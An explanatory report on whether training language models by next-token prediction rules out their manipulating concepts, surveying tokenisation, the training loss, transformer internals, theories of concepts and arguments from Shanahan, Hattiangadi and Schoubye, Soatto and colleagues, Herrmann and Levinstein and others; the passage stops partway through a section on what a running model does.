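# Does training on next-token prediction mean that a model does not manipulate concepts?

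## What next-token prediction is and what it means to manipulate a concept

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products built on them. Developers train these models in stages. In the first stage, the model is given the beginning of a passage and predicts what comes next, over and over, on up to trillions of words of text.

Many people conclude that a system trained only to guess the next word has learned which words tend to follow which, and therefore handles words but never concepts. Others think this doesn't follow, and some hold that learning to predict the next word well enough pushes a system towards concepts. The dispute is partly about what goes on inside trained networks and partly about what people mean by "concept", so understanding it requires some background on both.

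### Tokens and the training loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A compression procedure fixes the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol, without using the symbols' meaning. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On a large body of English text, the procedure starts from about a hundred characters and ends with a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens or more, in which most common words have their own token.

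In next-token prediction the model receives a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", an example that Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use, a good model puts most of its probability on "be". The training objective, or loss, scores the model on the token that actually came next:

loss = −log (probability the model gave to the actual next token)

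With natural logarithms, the loss on "be" is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, 0.11 if the probability was 0.9, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training averages the loss over all positions in the text and repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters (often billions of numbers) slightly in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable. The average never reaches zero, because no one can predict text perfectly. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation actually occurs.

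The phrase "next-token prediction" covers both training a model and generating text with it, two activities that *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes. During training, which is where the argument about concepts starts, the model always receives the real preceding text, even where its own prediction was wrong. During generation there is no real continuation, so the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

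### Why one token at a time covers whole texts

Predicting one token sounds like a narrow skill. As mathematics it is no restriction at all, because of the chain rule of probability. For any text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T,

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃ given x₁, x₂) × … × P(x_T given everything before it)

*Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) gives the example of the sentence "what is the next word that I am going to say". Its probability is the probability of starting with "what", times the probability of "is" after "what", times the probability of "the" after "what is", and so on to the end. This rule holds for every probability distribution over texts, however the texts were produced, including chess records, legal contracts and proofs. Conversely, any next-token model, applied repeatedly, defines a distribution over whole sequences, as *Next-Token Prediction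 and Regret Minimization* (2026) makes explicit. A next-token predictor and a probability model of entire texts are therefore mathematically equivalent.

The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so adding losses corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole text then has probability 0.09. The three losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, and their sum, 2.41, is the negative logarithm of 0.09. So lowering the next-token loss is the same as making whole texts from the training data more probable.

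"Only the next token" describes the format of the output and does not limit what the probabilities may depend on. The chain rule does not show whether a real network trained on finite data comes close to the right distribution, or how it would do so.

### How a transformer computes

Most large language models use a neural network design called the transformer. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which performs two operations. One is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" from each vector, then adds to each position a weighted mix of values, with more weight on those whose keys match that position's query. The other operation is a small conventional neural network that transforms each vector separately.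 In these models, attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so a vector never receives information from later tokens.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model computes its prediction from a single vector, the one at "in" after the last layer. Information from the tokens "New" and "Orleans" that makes "Louisiana" more likely than "banana" can reach that vector only through attention. Nobody programs which information attention should move. If the model has any concepts, they would have to be in its internal states, the vectors in the middle layers.

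It is tempting to picture each internal state as serving one prediction, that of the very next token. That picture is wrong, because later positions read the same state through attention. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the point out. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on the prediction made at position i. The computation at position i affects ℓᵢ, but also ℓᵢ₊₁, ℓᵢ₊₂ and every loss after that, so the signal that training sends back to it (the gradient) is a sum:

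signal to position i = signal from ℓᵢ + signal from all later losses

A state can therefore come to carry information that doesn't help predict the next token, provided it lowers the loss on later tokens. Monea and colleagues also built a transformer that uses separate vectors for predicting the next token and for carrying information forward. It reached a lower loss than the standard design at all five sizes they tested. At the largest, about 1.7 billion parameters, it matched the standard model's loss after training on 2.6 times fewer tokens. Carrying information forward is evidently a big enough job to compete with predicting the next token when one vector does both.

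*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) tested how much the later losses affect what a model learns. It compared very small models trained normally on simple children's stories with models given "myopic" training, which blocks the signal from later losses to earlier states. The method comes from *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu and colleagues, 2024). Blocking the signal raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, roughly the difference between an even choice among 13 tokens and one among 27. Parts of speech and grammatical relations could still be read from the myopic models' states about as well as from the normally trained models' states, so simple syntax did not need the later losses. In a separate toy task that takes two steps of attention, one building on the other, the myopic models failed outright.

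Rofin and colleagues call this route from later losses to earlier states pre-caching, a term they take from Wu and colleagues. They add a second route, which they call circuit sharing. The network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't help.

None of this amounts to planning a sentence in advance. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and more in larger ones. This is in some tension with the large effect on children's stories, and suggests that much depends on the model and the text. In Google's Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions were, if anything, less useful than others for reading off upcoming tokens. The evidence still supports the modest claim that training shapes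 internal states by how useful they are for predicting all the rest of the text.

All of this describes a base model, which has been trained only on next-token prediction. The chatbots most people use have also had post-training, which tunes the base model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, often by reinforcement learning.

### What a concept could be

*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) starts from the claim that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, and that categorising, inferring, remembering and learning all depend on them. Hardly anyone disputes this, but theories of concepts have little in common beyond it.

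On one view, a concept is an ability. To have the concept *cat* is to be able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences from the result; nothing in the head needs to stand for cats. Sorting alone would be a low bar, since even a thermostat sorts temperatures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on concepts points out that English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought.

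According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its place in a web of inferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of *vixen*. To possess the concept is to be ready to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that the role includes what a thought would have led to in other circumstances as well as what it does lead to. Proponents disagree about how far the web extends. Millière and Buckner note that Block's original version also included links to sensory input and behaviour. A model that has only text has neither in any straightforward sense.

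Most cognitive scientists now treat concepts as representations, things in the mind or brain that stand for something. A representation is conceptual if it can be recombined with others. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the standard statement of this idea, the Generality Constraint, in 1982. If someone can think that *a* is F and has the concept of being G, they must be able to think that *a* is G. For example, anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. Someone who could think only the first would have a single unstructured response, not a concept of Jerry, Paul or loving.

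Evans meant this as a constraint on theories of human thought. *Varieties of the generality constraint* describes how later authors, including Elisabeth Camp, put it to other uses. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) requires only that a thinker be capable of many of the possible recombinations, rather than all of them. But she also requires that the thinker be able to entertain them without directly encountering the thing in question. An animal that represents food only while food is in front of it does not meet this second requirement. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, likewise stresses that people use concepts to work out what is the case or what to do without being prompted by a current stimulus. He adds that research has concentrated on categorising mostly because experiments on it are easier to design. What this would require of a language model is debatable, since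 all its processing starts from some input. A fair counterpart is the use of a representation when the text has not named the thing.

A definition of manipulating a concept should not settle the question in advance. In this report, a concept is a reusable internal representation of a kind, a property or a thing that stays the same across different wordings and is used in inference. A model manipulates a concept when it uses such a representation in a computation by combining it with others, drawing consequences from it, or substituting it for another. This definition does not require consciousness or any likeness to human thought.

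### Five tests

We can't tell from definitions what to look for in a network. In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) complains that the field still lacks criteria for distinguishing a concept that a model encodes from a feature that only correlates with the tool a researcher used to find it. The theories above suggest five tests, listed from least to most demanding.

1. Tracking across wordings. Does one internal state respond to the same thing under many descriptions, and stay quiet for its neighbours? Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the Golden Gate Bridge, which a text may call San Francisco's most famous landmark or name in another language altogether. A state that responds to all of these but equally to any other famous landmark tracks landmarks and not that bridge.

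2. Causal use. Does the model's output depend on the state in the way its supposed meaning predicts? Information can sit in a network without doing any work there. The remedy is an intervention, which changes the state and watches what happens. Take "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". If removing the information that the subject is plural makes the model produce the wrong verb form, then the model was relying on it.

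3. Recombination. Can the representation enter into new combinations with others, as the Generality Constraint requires? Experimenters can test this by holding combinations back, for instance by training a model on texts where a certain word occurs only as a subject and then testing it with the word as an object.

4. Room for error. Can the state be *wrong*? Philosophers' stock example is a frog whose brain state fires at flies and sometimes at bees. If the state stands for whatever sets it off, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. To count a bee as an error, a theory has to say what the state is supposed to respond to, and many theories look for the answer in a history of selection or learning.

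5. Reference to things. Is the representation about the bridge itself, and not just about a position among other representations? On externalist theories this depends partly on facts outside the thinker. A person who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles has a false belief about arthritis, and is still thinking about arthritis.

Experiments can also help test for error. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Millière and Buckner propose checking whether a probe, a small separate model that detects a property in the internal state, finds "plural" there. If it does, and if changing the state back to "singular" corrects the verb, then the mistake looks like misrepresentation, meaning that the state carried the wrong information and the model used it. Their proposal still needs a theory to supply the standard of correctness, because no intervention can supply one.

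Even the easiest test can give false positives more easily than one might expect. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that other researchers had trained to read from a model's states whether a sentence was true. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but on a set of common facts their accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences. They had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief-like states (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use) are a matter of degree, and these five tests are best read in the same way, since people's ability to recombine concepts is also limited.

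The working definition of manipulating a concept consists of tracking, causal use and recombination. Reference and room for error are further requirements, which some philosophers include in the notion of a concept and others treat separately. A system need not meet these requirements in order. On an externalist theory, a word may refer to a thing even if its user can infer almost nothing about it, so a system could meet the requirement for reference while doing badly on recombination.

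### The argument from training

With these terms in hand, the common argument is short:

- Premise: training has adjusted a base model only to lower its loss in predicting the next token.
- Conclusion: the model does not manipulate concepts.

Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence ...". This is similar to the argument that a model trained on next-token prediction does not manipulate concepts.

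The premise is true of base models. It does not yield the conclusion by itself, because it is about the quantity that training lowered, while the conclusion is about the process inside the network. Imagine two networks that give identical probabilities for every text up to some length, and so have identical losses. One finds its answers in a gigantic table with an entry for each possible text. The other computes them from internal states that pass the tests for tracking, causal use and recombination. One could suppose that training had adjusted both for next-token loss and nothing else. The premise would then hold for both networks and the conclusion for only one. (The table is far too large to build, but validity is a matter of what could be so.)

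The argument therefore needs a second premise to link the training task to the internal process, namely that a system trained only to predict tokens uses only statistics of tokens internally. People who accept the argument can mean different things by this. Some make a claim about mechanism, that word statistics are enough to reach the losses models actually reach and that training finds nothing beyond them. Experiments on trained networks can provide evidence for or against that claim. Others make a claim about content, that text alone cannot make internal states *about* anything outside text, however elaborate those states become. The claim about content could be true even if a model passed the tests for tracking, causal use and recombination, because it disputes whether the model's states can refer to things or be wrong about them.

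Refuting the second premise in both versions would remove one argument that language models lack concepts, but it would not show that they have concepts, let alone that they use them as people do.

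## The case that prediction training leaves only statistics of words

### Shanahan on what a bare model does

The sentence about sequence prediction that Herrmann and Levinstein quote comes from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022). Shanahan begins with the bare language model, which is the trained network without the chat program around it. According to Shanahan, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words most often follow those words in the vast public body of text, rather than asking about history, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question.

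He adds two more prompts. "Twinkle twinkle" should be followed by "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" should be followed by "the Shire". A human reader sees the three completed prompts as a fact about the real world, a line of a nursery rhyme and a fact about a fictional world. For the bare model, completing each of the three is the same task, and nothing in that task separates truths from verse.

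The central step in the argument is Shanahan's distinction between knowing which word is likely to come next and knowing a fact. A model might be said to know that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, then knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

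He is right that these are different things to know, but a system can have both kinds of knowledge. A geography teacher also expects the word "Burundi" there, because she knows where Burundi is. The contrast shows that predicting well isn't enough to establish knowledge, but it leaves open how any particular system does it.

Shanahan anticipates part of this reply, that training may produce internal mechanisms that deserve words like "knowledge" and "belief". He grants that a model can contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. But he denies that any such mechanism could by itself be sensitive to truth, because the bare model cannot compare its words with reality or check them with other speakers. This argument is about the ability to check, which a network could lack even if it passed the tests for tracking, causal use and recombination.

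Shanahan takes no position on meaning, and he finds it harder to say whether a model reasons than whether it has beliefs. Logic doesn't depend on subject matter: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. So a model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that it reasons. He writes that researchers could fully trust a bare model's reasoning only if they reverse engineered the model and found a mechanism that is faithful to logic. He thus allows that prediction training might produce such a mechanism, a possibility that the argument from training rules out.

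### How Shanahan qualifies the argument

Shanahan thinks it makes no sense to say that a bare model believes anything. He thinks it does make sense to say this of a chatbot, but that it is false of a simple one. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a progression from simple chatbots to models that also take images, then models that can fetch web pages or run code, then models that control a robot or an avatar. In his example, a person can walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water and report back, but a text-only chatbot cannot. The closer a system comes to doing this, the fewer caveats the word "belief" needs.

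Pictures alone don't remove his doubts. In the original paper, he points out that a system that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the kennel in the photograph rather than the dog.

In the 2024 note, Shanahan also corrects a common reading of the original. His claim was about when it is appropriate to use certain words. He says he does not hold the reductionist view that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs, and he regrets wording that suggested it. He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as".

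Shanahan suggested at a colloquium in Oxford that a chatbot role-plays characters who believe and want things, without believing or wanting anything itself, Storrs-Fox reports in *Write Up*. The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam replied that playing a role may itself require beliefs and intentions. He also asked how to distinguish playing at something from actually doing it, since chess computers really do play chess.

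Shanahan went further in a talk at University College London in May 2026, according to the translated transcript in ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026). He said that learning how a model works inside can make it more appropriate to say that the model understands. His example was research by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, on how a model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two are combined to give the answer. He was content to say that the model understands addition in a very peculiar way, though he remained more cautious about "belief". Using his 2022 sentence to argue that the inside of a model need not be examined therefore contradicts his own view.

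### Trained on tokens "from start to finish"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a much stronger denial in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that words have meaning only through the intentions and beliefs of whoever produces them, and that language models have none of the right kind. They support the second claim partly by arguing from how the models are trained.

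They require only implicit beliefs, which need not be conscious or articulate. They define an implicit belief as one that stores information about a system in internal units that correspond to the things in that system and vary with those things' properties. A speaker of English has implicit beliefs about what English words mean, even if she could never state them. The question is whether a language model has anything similar.

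Their first reason for saying no is that tokenisation destroys information about meaning, because byte-pair encoding relies only on frequency. Each token also gets a single number, so "bat" has the same code in a text about cricket as in a text about caves. They add that the same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans once these are converted to tokens. They argue that nothing in the network carries the information that its vectors stand for language.

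They argue that because "from start to finish, LLMs are trained to predict tokens", any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the missing token. A New Yorker asked how to get from the neighbourhood of Jackson Heights to New York University remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and that this is near the university. On their account, a model has no memories about Jackson Heights to consult, only stored likelihoods of some tokens occurring with others. They also say that models cannot acquire concepts from their training data, or at least that nobody has a reason to think they can without an explanation of how they do it.

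The point that "bat" has a single code for both meanings applies only at the network's input. Attention then mixes in the context, so by the middle layers "bat" in a cricket report and "bat" in a description of a cave can have quite different vectors. Whether this difference amounts to two concepts has to be tested by experiment, but the single code at the input doesn't rule it out.

The inference from the training task has a different weakness, which comes from the definition of implicit belief. If having implicit beliefs about the subway means having internal units that correspond to its stations and lines, then a network with such units has those beliefs, whatever task produced the units. We have to examine the network's internals to find out whether it has them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a process in which tokens go in, the network calculates how they relate, and probabilities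 come out. They infer from this description that nothing in between is about subways.

The paper's strongest point comes near the end. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings, and every statistic of the text had stayed the same, training would plausibly have produced the same weights and outputs. We therefore can't tell from the internal workings alone whether the model's "bat" is about bats or something else.

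They make a similar point about logic. A system may follow the rules for "and" perfectly, but so does an electrical circuit whose states stand for high and low voltage.

However, these arguments are about content and don't address the claim about mechanism. If the two models have identical weights, they also have identical internal structure, which may be a mere record of word sequences or something much more like a map. Their histories would still differ, and some philosophers think that history helps determine what a state is about.

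### Sentences grouped by what comes next

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, give the denial a mathematical form. They define a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences, in which any member can stand in for any other. To say which sentences are equivalent, one needs a function φ that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a rule for sorting those lists into classes. For a model trained only on prediction, φ is the model's output:

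φ(x) = the logarithm of P(next token given x), with one number for each token in the vocabulary

They argue that a pretrained model can therefore equate two sentences only if it gives them similar next-token probabilities. They add that nothing follows the end-of-sentence marker, so training gives the model nothing to predict from a complete sentence. They conclude that "there is no meaning to be found in a pre-trained LLM".

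A toy example tests the first step. Suppose that each word is a token, and that a small body of text has these statistics:

| Text so far | Probabilities for the next token |
|---|---|
| Mia has a cat. Her pet | "often" 1.0 |
| Mia has a dog. Her pet | "often" 1.0 |
| Mia has a cat. Her pet often | "meows" 0.9, "sleeps" 0.1 |
| Mia has a dog. Her pet often | "barks" 0.9, "sleeps" 0.1 |

The two texts have exactly the same next-token probabilities after "pet", so this rule puts them in one class. But their probabilities differ one token later. The chain rule, which Soatto and colleagues themselves use, gives "often meows" a probability of 0.9 after the first text and 0 after the second.

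If the two texts are equally common, a model that treated them alike throughout would do best on the last token by giving probability 0.45 to "meows", 0.45 to "barks" and 0.1 to "sleeps", for an average loss of 0.95. A model that distinguishes the animals can reach 0.33. The difference between cat and dog must therefore affect the computation somewhere, even though it doesn't change the output at "pet". The state at "pet" could encode it, or attention could retrieve it from the earlier word when it is needed.

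So the claim holds for a single output but not for the model as a whole. Calling two texts equivalent when they have the same probabilities for every possible continuation would repair the definition enough to separate the cat from the dog, but it still wouldn't capture sameness of meaning. "Mia has a cat" and "A cat belongs to Mia" mean the same thing, but the stiffer wording of the second makes slightly different continuations likely. Conversely, if no one had ever written anything that distinguished two species of beetle, sentences about them would have the same continuation probabilities but still be about different beetles.

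Deciding which differences between continuations matter requires a standard. Soatto and colleagues hold that this standard must come from outside the text, for example from human annotators, and the toy example does not refute this. Their argument about the end marker is weaker, because in the training of most large models the marker comes at the end of a whole document, and a sentence in the middle of a document is followed by more text.

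They also gave base models pairs of replies and had them pick the one that human raters had preferred, with two worked examples in the prompt. Always giving the same answer was right 50 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. GPT-2-XL scored almost exactly the same as this constant answer on all six datasets. LLaMA-7B, a stronger base model, scored 61.1 per cent on helpfulness, where the constant answer scored 50.3, but did no better than the constant answer on harmlessness. Models built for the task scored between 68 and 78 per cent.

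Soatto and colleagues take this to confirm that base models have no meanings, but the test seems a poor measure of that. By their account, a version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on human examples should have had meanings, yet it scored 51.1 per cent on one dataset where giving the same answer every time scored 53.8. Results also varied widely with the choice of prompt. The scores measure how well a model picks up raters' preferences from two examples, and a model could fail at that for many reasons.

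### Counting, lookup tables and parrots

A simple picture of statistical prediction makes these arguments attractive. Before neural networks took over, the standard language model was the n-gram model, which counts runs of n words. With n = 3, for example:

P("sat" given "the cat") = (number of times "the cat sat" occurs) ÷ (number of times "the cat" occurs)

A simple language model can predict the next word from counts. If "the cat" occurs 100 times in its training text and "sat" follows it 40 times, the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.4 after "the cat". Nothing in such a model resembles a concept of a cat. Beckmann and Queloz describe a deflationary view that large language models do the same thing on a vast scale.

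Counting is inadequate even for fairly short sequences of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and almost none of them occur in any body of text. Millière and Buckner recount a related objection that the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is ungrammatical, yet a statistical model of the time might have given both the same low probability. Counts of short sequences also miss connections between distant words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that predicts each word from the previous two would use only "the cabinet" and favour "is" over the correct "are". According to Millière and Buckner, many tests suggest that modern models are sensitive to the grammatical structure in such cases.

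These failures disappear if the stored runs are as long as the whole conversation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, now known as Blockhead. It stores all possible exchanges up to some length, looks up what the other person has typed, and returns the stored reply. Block used it against the Turing test, which judges intelligence by conversation alone. If Blockhead converses perfectly but understands nothing, then conversation can't prove understanding, and a model's fluent answers alone can't refute a sceptic who denies that it manipulates concepts.

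It doesn't show that real models work this way. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible exchanges of just 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for a model to store. Millière and Buckner note that language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that is not in the training data. Shanahan likewise rejects the idea that models cut and paste fragments of their training text.

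Sceptics can fall back on the subtler claim that models interpolate, doing well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on others. As evidence for this, Millière and Buckner note that small changes in the wording of a task can make performance collapse. Whether interpolation involves only word statistics depends on what makes cases similar. If they share words, the model is still working with word statistics, but if they involve the same kind of thing under different descriptions, the model's measure of similarity already functions partly as a concept.

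The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published in 2021. "Stochastic" means random, and a stochastic parrot is a system that stitches together forms of words from its training data, according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other matters, such as energy use, biased training data and people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent text. It also claims that language models produce text without a model of the world or an intention to communicate. The paper bases this claim mainly on what the training data leaves out, and does not examine the inside of a network. It does not claim that models only repeat whole passages, though people sometimes understand the phrase that way.

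In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) compare language models with an ideal predictor that averages over every program that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can fully carry out this calculation. They argue that lowering next-token loss cannot by itself produce such a predictor, because the loss rewards only a match with the probabilities in the data.

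Zenil and colleagues tested 26 models on sequences of digits from small programs, against a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that averages several codes, and gives this one at least a tenth of the weight, can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. This counts against the idea that prediction training leads to ideal reasoning about causes, but it is not evidence that models don't manipulate concepts. Zenil and colleagues say they do not assume that networks cannot learn internal algorithms or structured representations.

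*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes up Wittgenstein's idea that words have meaning through their use in shared human practices. On this view, a model can match the regularities of those practices without taking part in the correction and mutual adjustment that give them significance. This argument relies little on the prediction task.

### The premise each version adds

Each version needs something beyond the fact that training lowered next-token loss:

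- Shanahan's 2022 sentence supports a denial of concepts only if a system must be able to check its words against the world, or with other speakers, before it can have any. He required this for belief and did not extend it to concepts.
- Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that a system trained to predict tokens can have internal states only about tokens. Their example of English* supports a weaker premise, that internal structure alone does not determine what a state is about.
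- Soatto and colleagues assume that whatever a sentence means to a model must show up in its probabilities for the very next token. The cat and the dog are a counterexample.
- The argument in *Asymmetric Communication* requires that meaning depend on taking part in human practices, so it would apply equally to a text-only model trained on some other task.
- The counting picture relies on the claim about mechanism, that training finds nothing beyond word statistics.

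## The case that a training objective does not reveal the method learned

These premises are all meant to connect the training task with what happens inside the network. Several philosophers think that no such connection holds in general, because a training objective determines what counts as a good score but not how a system achieves it. If they are right, the argument from training is invalid even if language models turn out to have no concepts.

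### Goals and methods

Herrmann and Levinstein trace the argument to the mistake of inferring how a system achieves its goal (or, more carefully, its training objective) from what that goal is. An investor who cares only about her returns still has beliefs about companies, since she relies on them to earn those returns. Similarly, keeping track of which sentences are true could help a model predict text, even though the loss never rewards truth as such.

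They don't conclude that models do this, and say they are entirely open to the possibility that models have no belief-like states. A mechanism for working out the facts doesn't improve prediction when the best prediction is the same whatever the facts are.

Even the simplest language models show that the objective doesn't fix the method. Take the n-gram model that has seen "the cat" 100 times, followed by "sat" 40 times. Suppose it gives "sat" a probability q, and treat all other words as a single alternative. Its average loss after "the cat" is

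average loss = −0.4 log q − 0.6 log (1 − q)

The loss is 0.78 at q = 0.2, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at q = 0.4. So counting gives exactly the probability that minimises next-token loss for a model that sees only the previous two words. A counting table and a transformer can therefore have the same objective, although the table looks up a stored ratio and the transformer passes vectors through many layers. The transformer may also use only word statistics, but explaining why would require citing its design, size or training data as well as the objective.

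A network can change its method during training while the objective stays the same. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Early in training, the network had memorised the answers, so it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it was using a general procedure and did well on new examples too.

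Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies to the challenge that models are trained only to predict the next word. Two address the inference from this training to a lack of understanding. Human learning also involves a great deal of pattern recognition, so if such learning ruled out understanding, people would lack it too. Representing the world may also be an efficient way to predict text, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. The other two replies cite abilities that nobody explicitly trained, such as picking up a task from a few examples, and structured states found inside models. These bear on whether models manipulate concepts, not on whether the inference is valid.

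### The comparison with evolution

Herrmann and Levinstein support their diagnosis by comparing training to natural selection, which favours whatever helps organisms pass on their genes. People are partly a product of natural selection, yet they track the truth in at least some domains. The philosopher David Chalmers had made the same comparison in a 2022 lecture, published as *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). Even if evolved creatures only maximise fitness, the best ways of doing so turned out to include seeing and flying. Likewise, he suggests, the best way to minimise prediction error may include a model of the world.

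The blogger Scott Alexander develops this comparison further in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026). He describes the brain as the product of nested optimisation, in which one process of gradual improvement sets up another. Evolution is the outermost process. A genome can't contain the words of a person's native language or their mother's face, so it provides ways of learning. According to the theory of predictive coding, the most powerful of these is prediction. The brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Someone who has learned that tigers pounce can better predict what they will see next when facing one.

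Alexander then finds a counterpart in AI for each level:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What learning builds | A model of the world, and procedures such as carrying the one | By his account, probably also a model of the world |
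| Low-level detail | Patterns of activity in nerve cells | Geometric patterns in vectors, as in an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks |

"Next-token predictor" describes a language model at the level of the learning process, and he argues that people are predictors at that level too. A child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". An adult doing a sum works through steps such as carrying the one. Having learned by prediction doesn't mean she is guessing the teacher's next word, and she certainly isn't thinking about reproduction.

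### Where brains and models differ

Alexander concedes that the simple comparison with evolution is "slightly off", because it matches evolution, the outer process in people, with the learning process in models. He considers predictive coding a closer match, though not an exact one. But the comparison with evolution is safer for refuting an inference from training objective to learned method, because hardly anyone disputes that natural selection produced brains, whereas predictive coding is a disputed theory of the brain.

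Evolution relies on random mutations, while training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this difference but think it doesn't matter, since both processes create a standard of success. A more important difference is that evolution tests animals against the world, while training tests a model against text. An animal that is wrong about tigers may die, but a language model that is wrong about tigers has a higher loss only if the text is right about them. If everyone wrote the same falsehood, training would favour repeating it. People also act, and can move to get a better look, which a base model doesn't do in training.

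Despite these differences, people are a counterexample to the principle that the argument from training needs, which is something like "a system optimised only for X does nothing internally except X". The differences would be serious if the comparison had to show that models resemble people, but one counterexample is enough to refute the principle. A sceptic could restrict the principle to networks trained on text, to exclude people, but would then have to support it with facts about such networks, and the training objective alone can't provide that support.

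The comparison with evolution can't show that models have concepts. Selection for reproduction has produced organisms that have concepts, such as humans, and organisms that don't, such as bacteria and grasses. Knowing that a system was optimised for some simple quantity therefore tells us little about whether it has concepts. Alexander's claim that the inside of a model probably looks like a world model, as a person's does, needs evidence from inside models.

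### What a running model does

The dispute so far has been about how the model was trained. A sceptic may reply that the finished model also predicts the next token, since it takes in text and outputs probabilities.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why anyone should stop at that description. On a still lower level, the model only does arithmetic on lists of numbers, but nobody says that it is just a number cruncher and has nothing to do with words. They think a description in terms of tokens goes too low as well, because it leaves things unexplained. (They also argue that a system's function can change, as when a wallpaper cleaner called Play-Doh became a toy, but for language models this depends on post-training.)

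Their example is a pair of models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why the first can answer who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to include what each model has learned.

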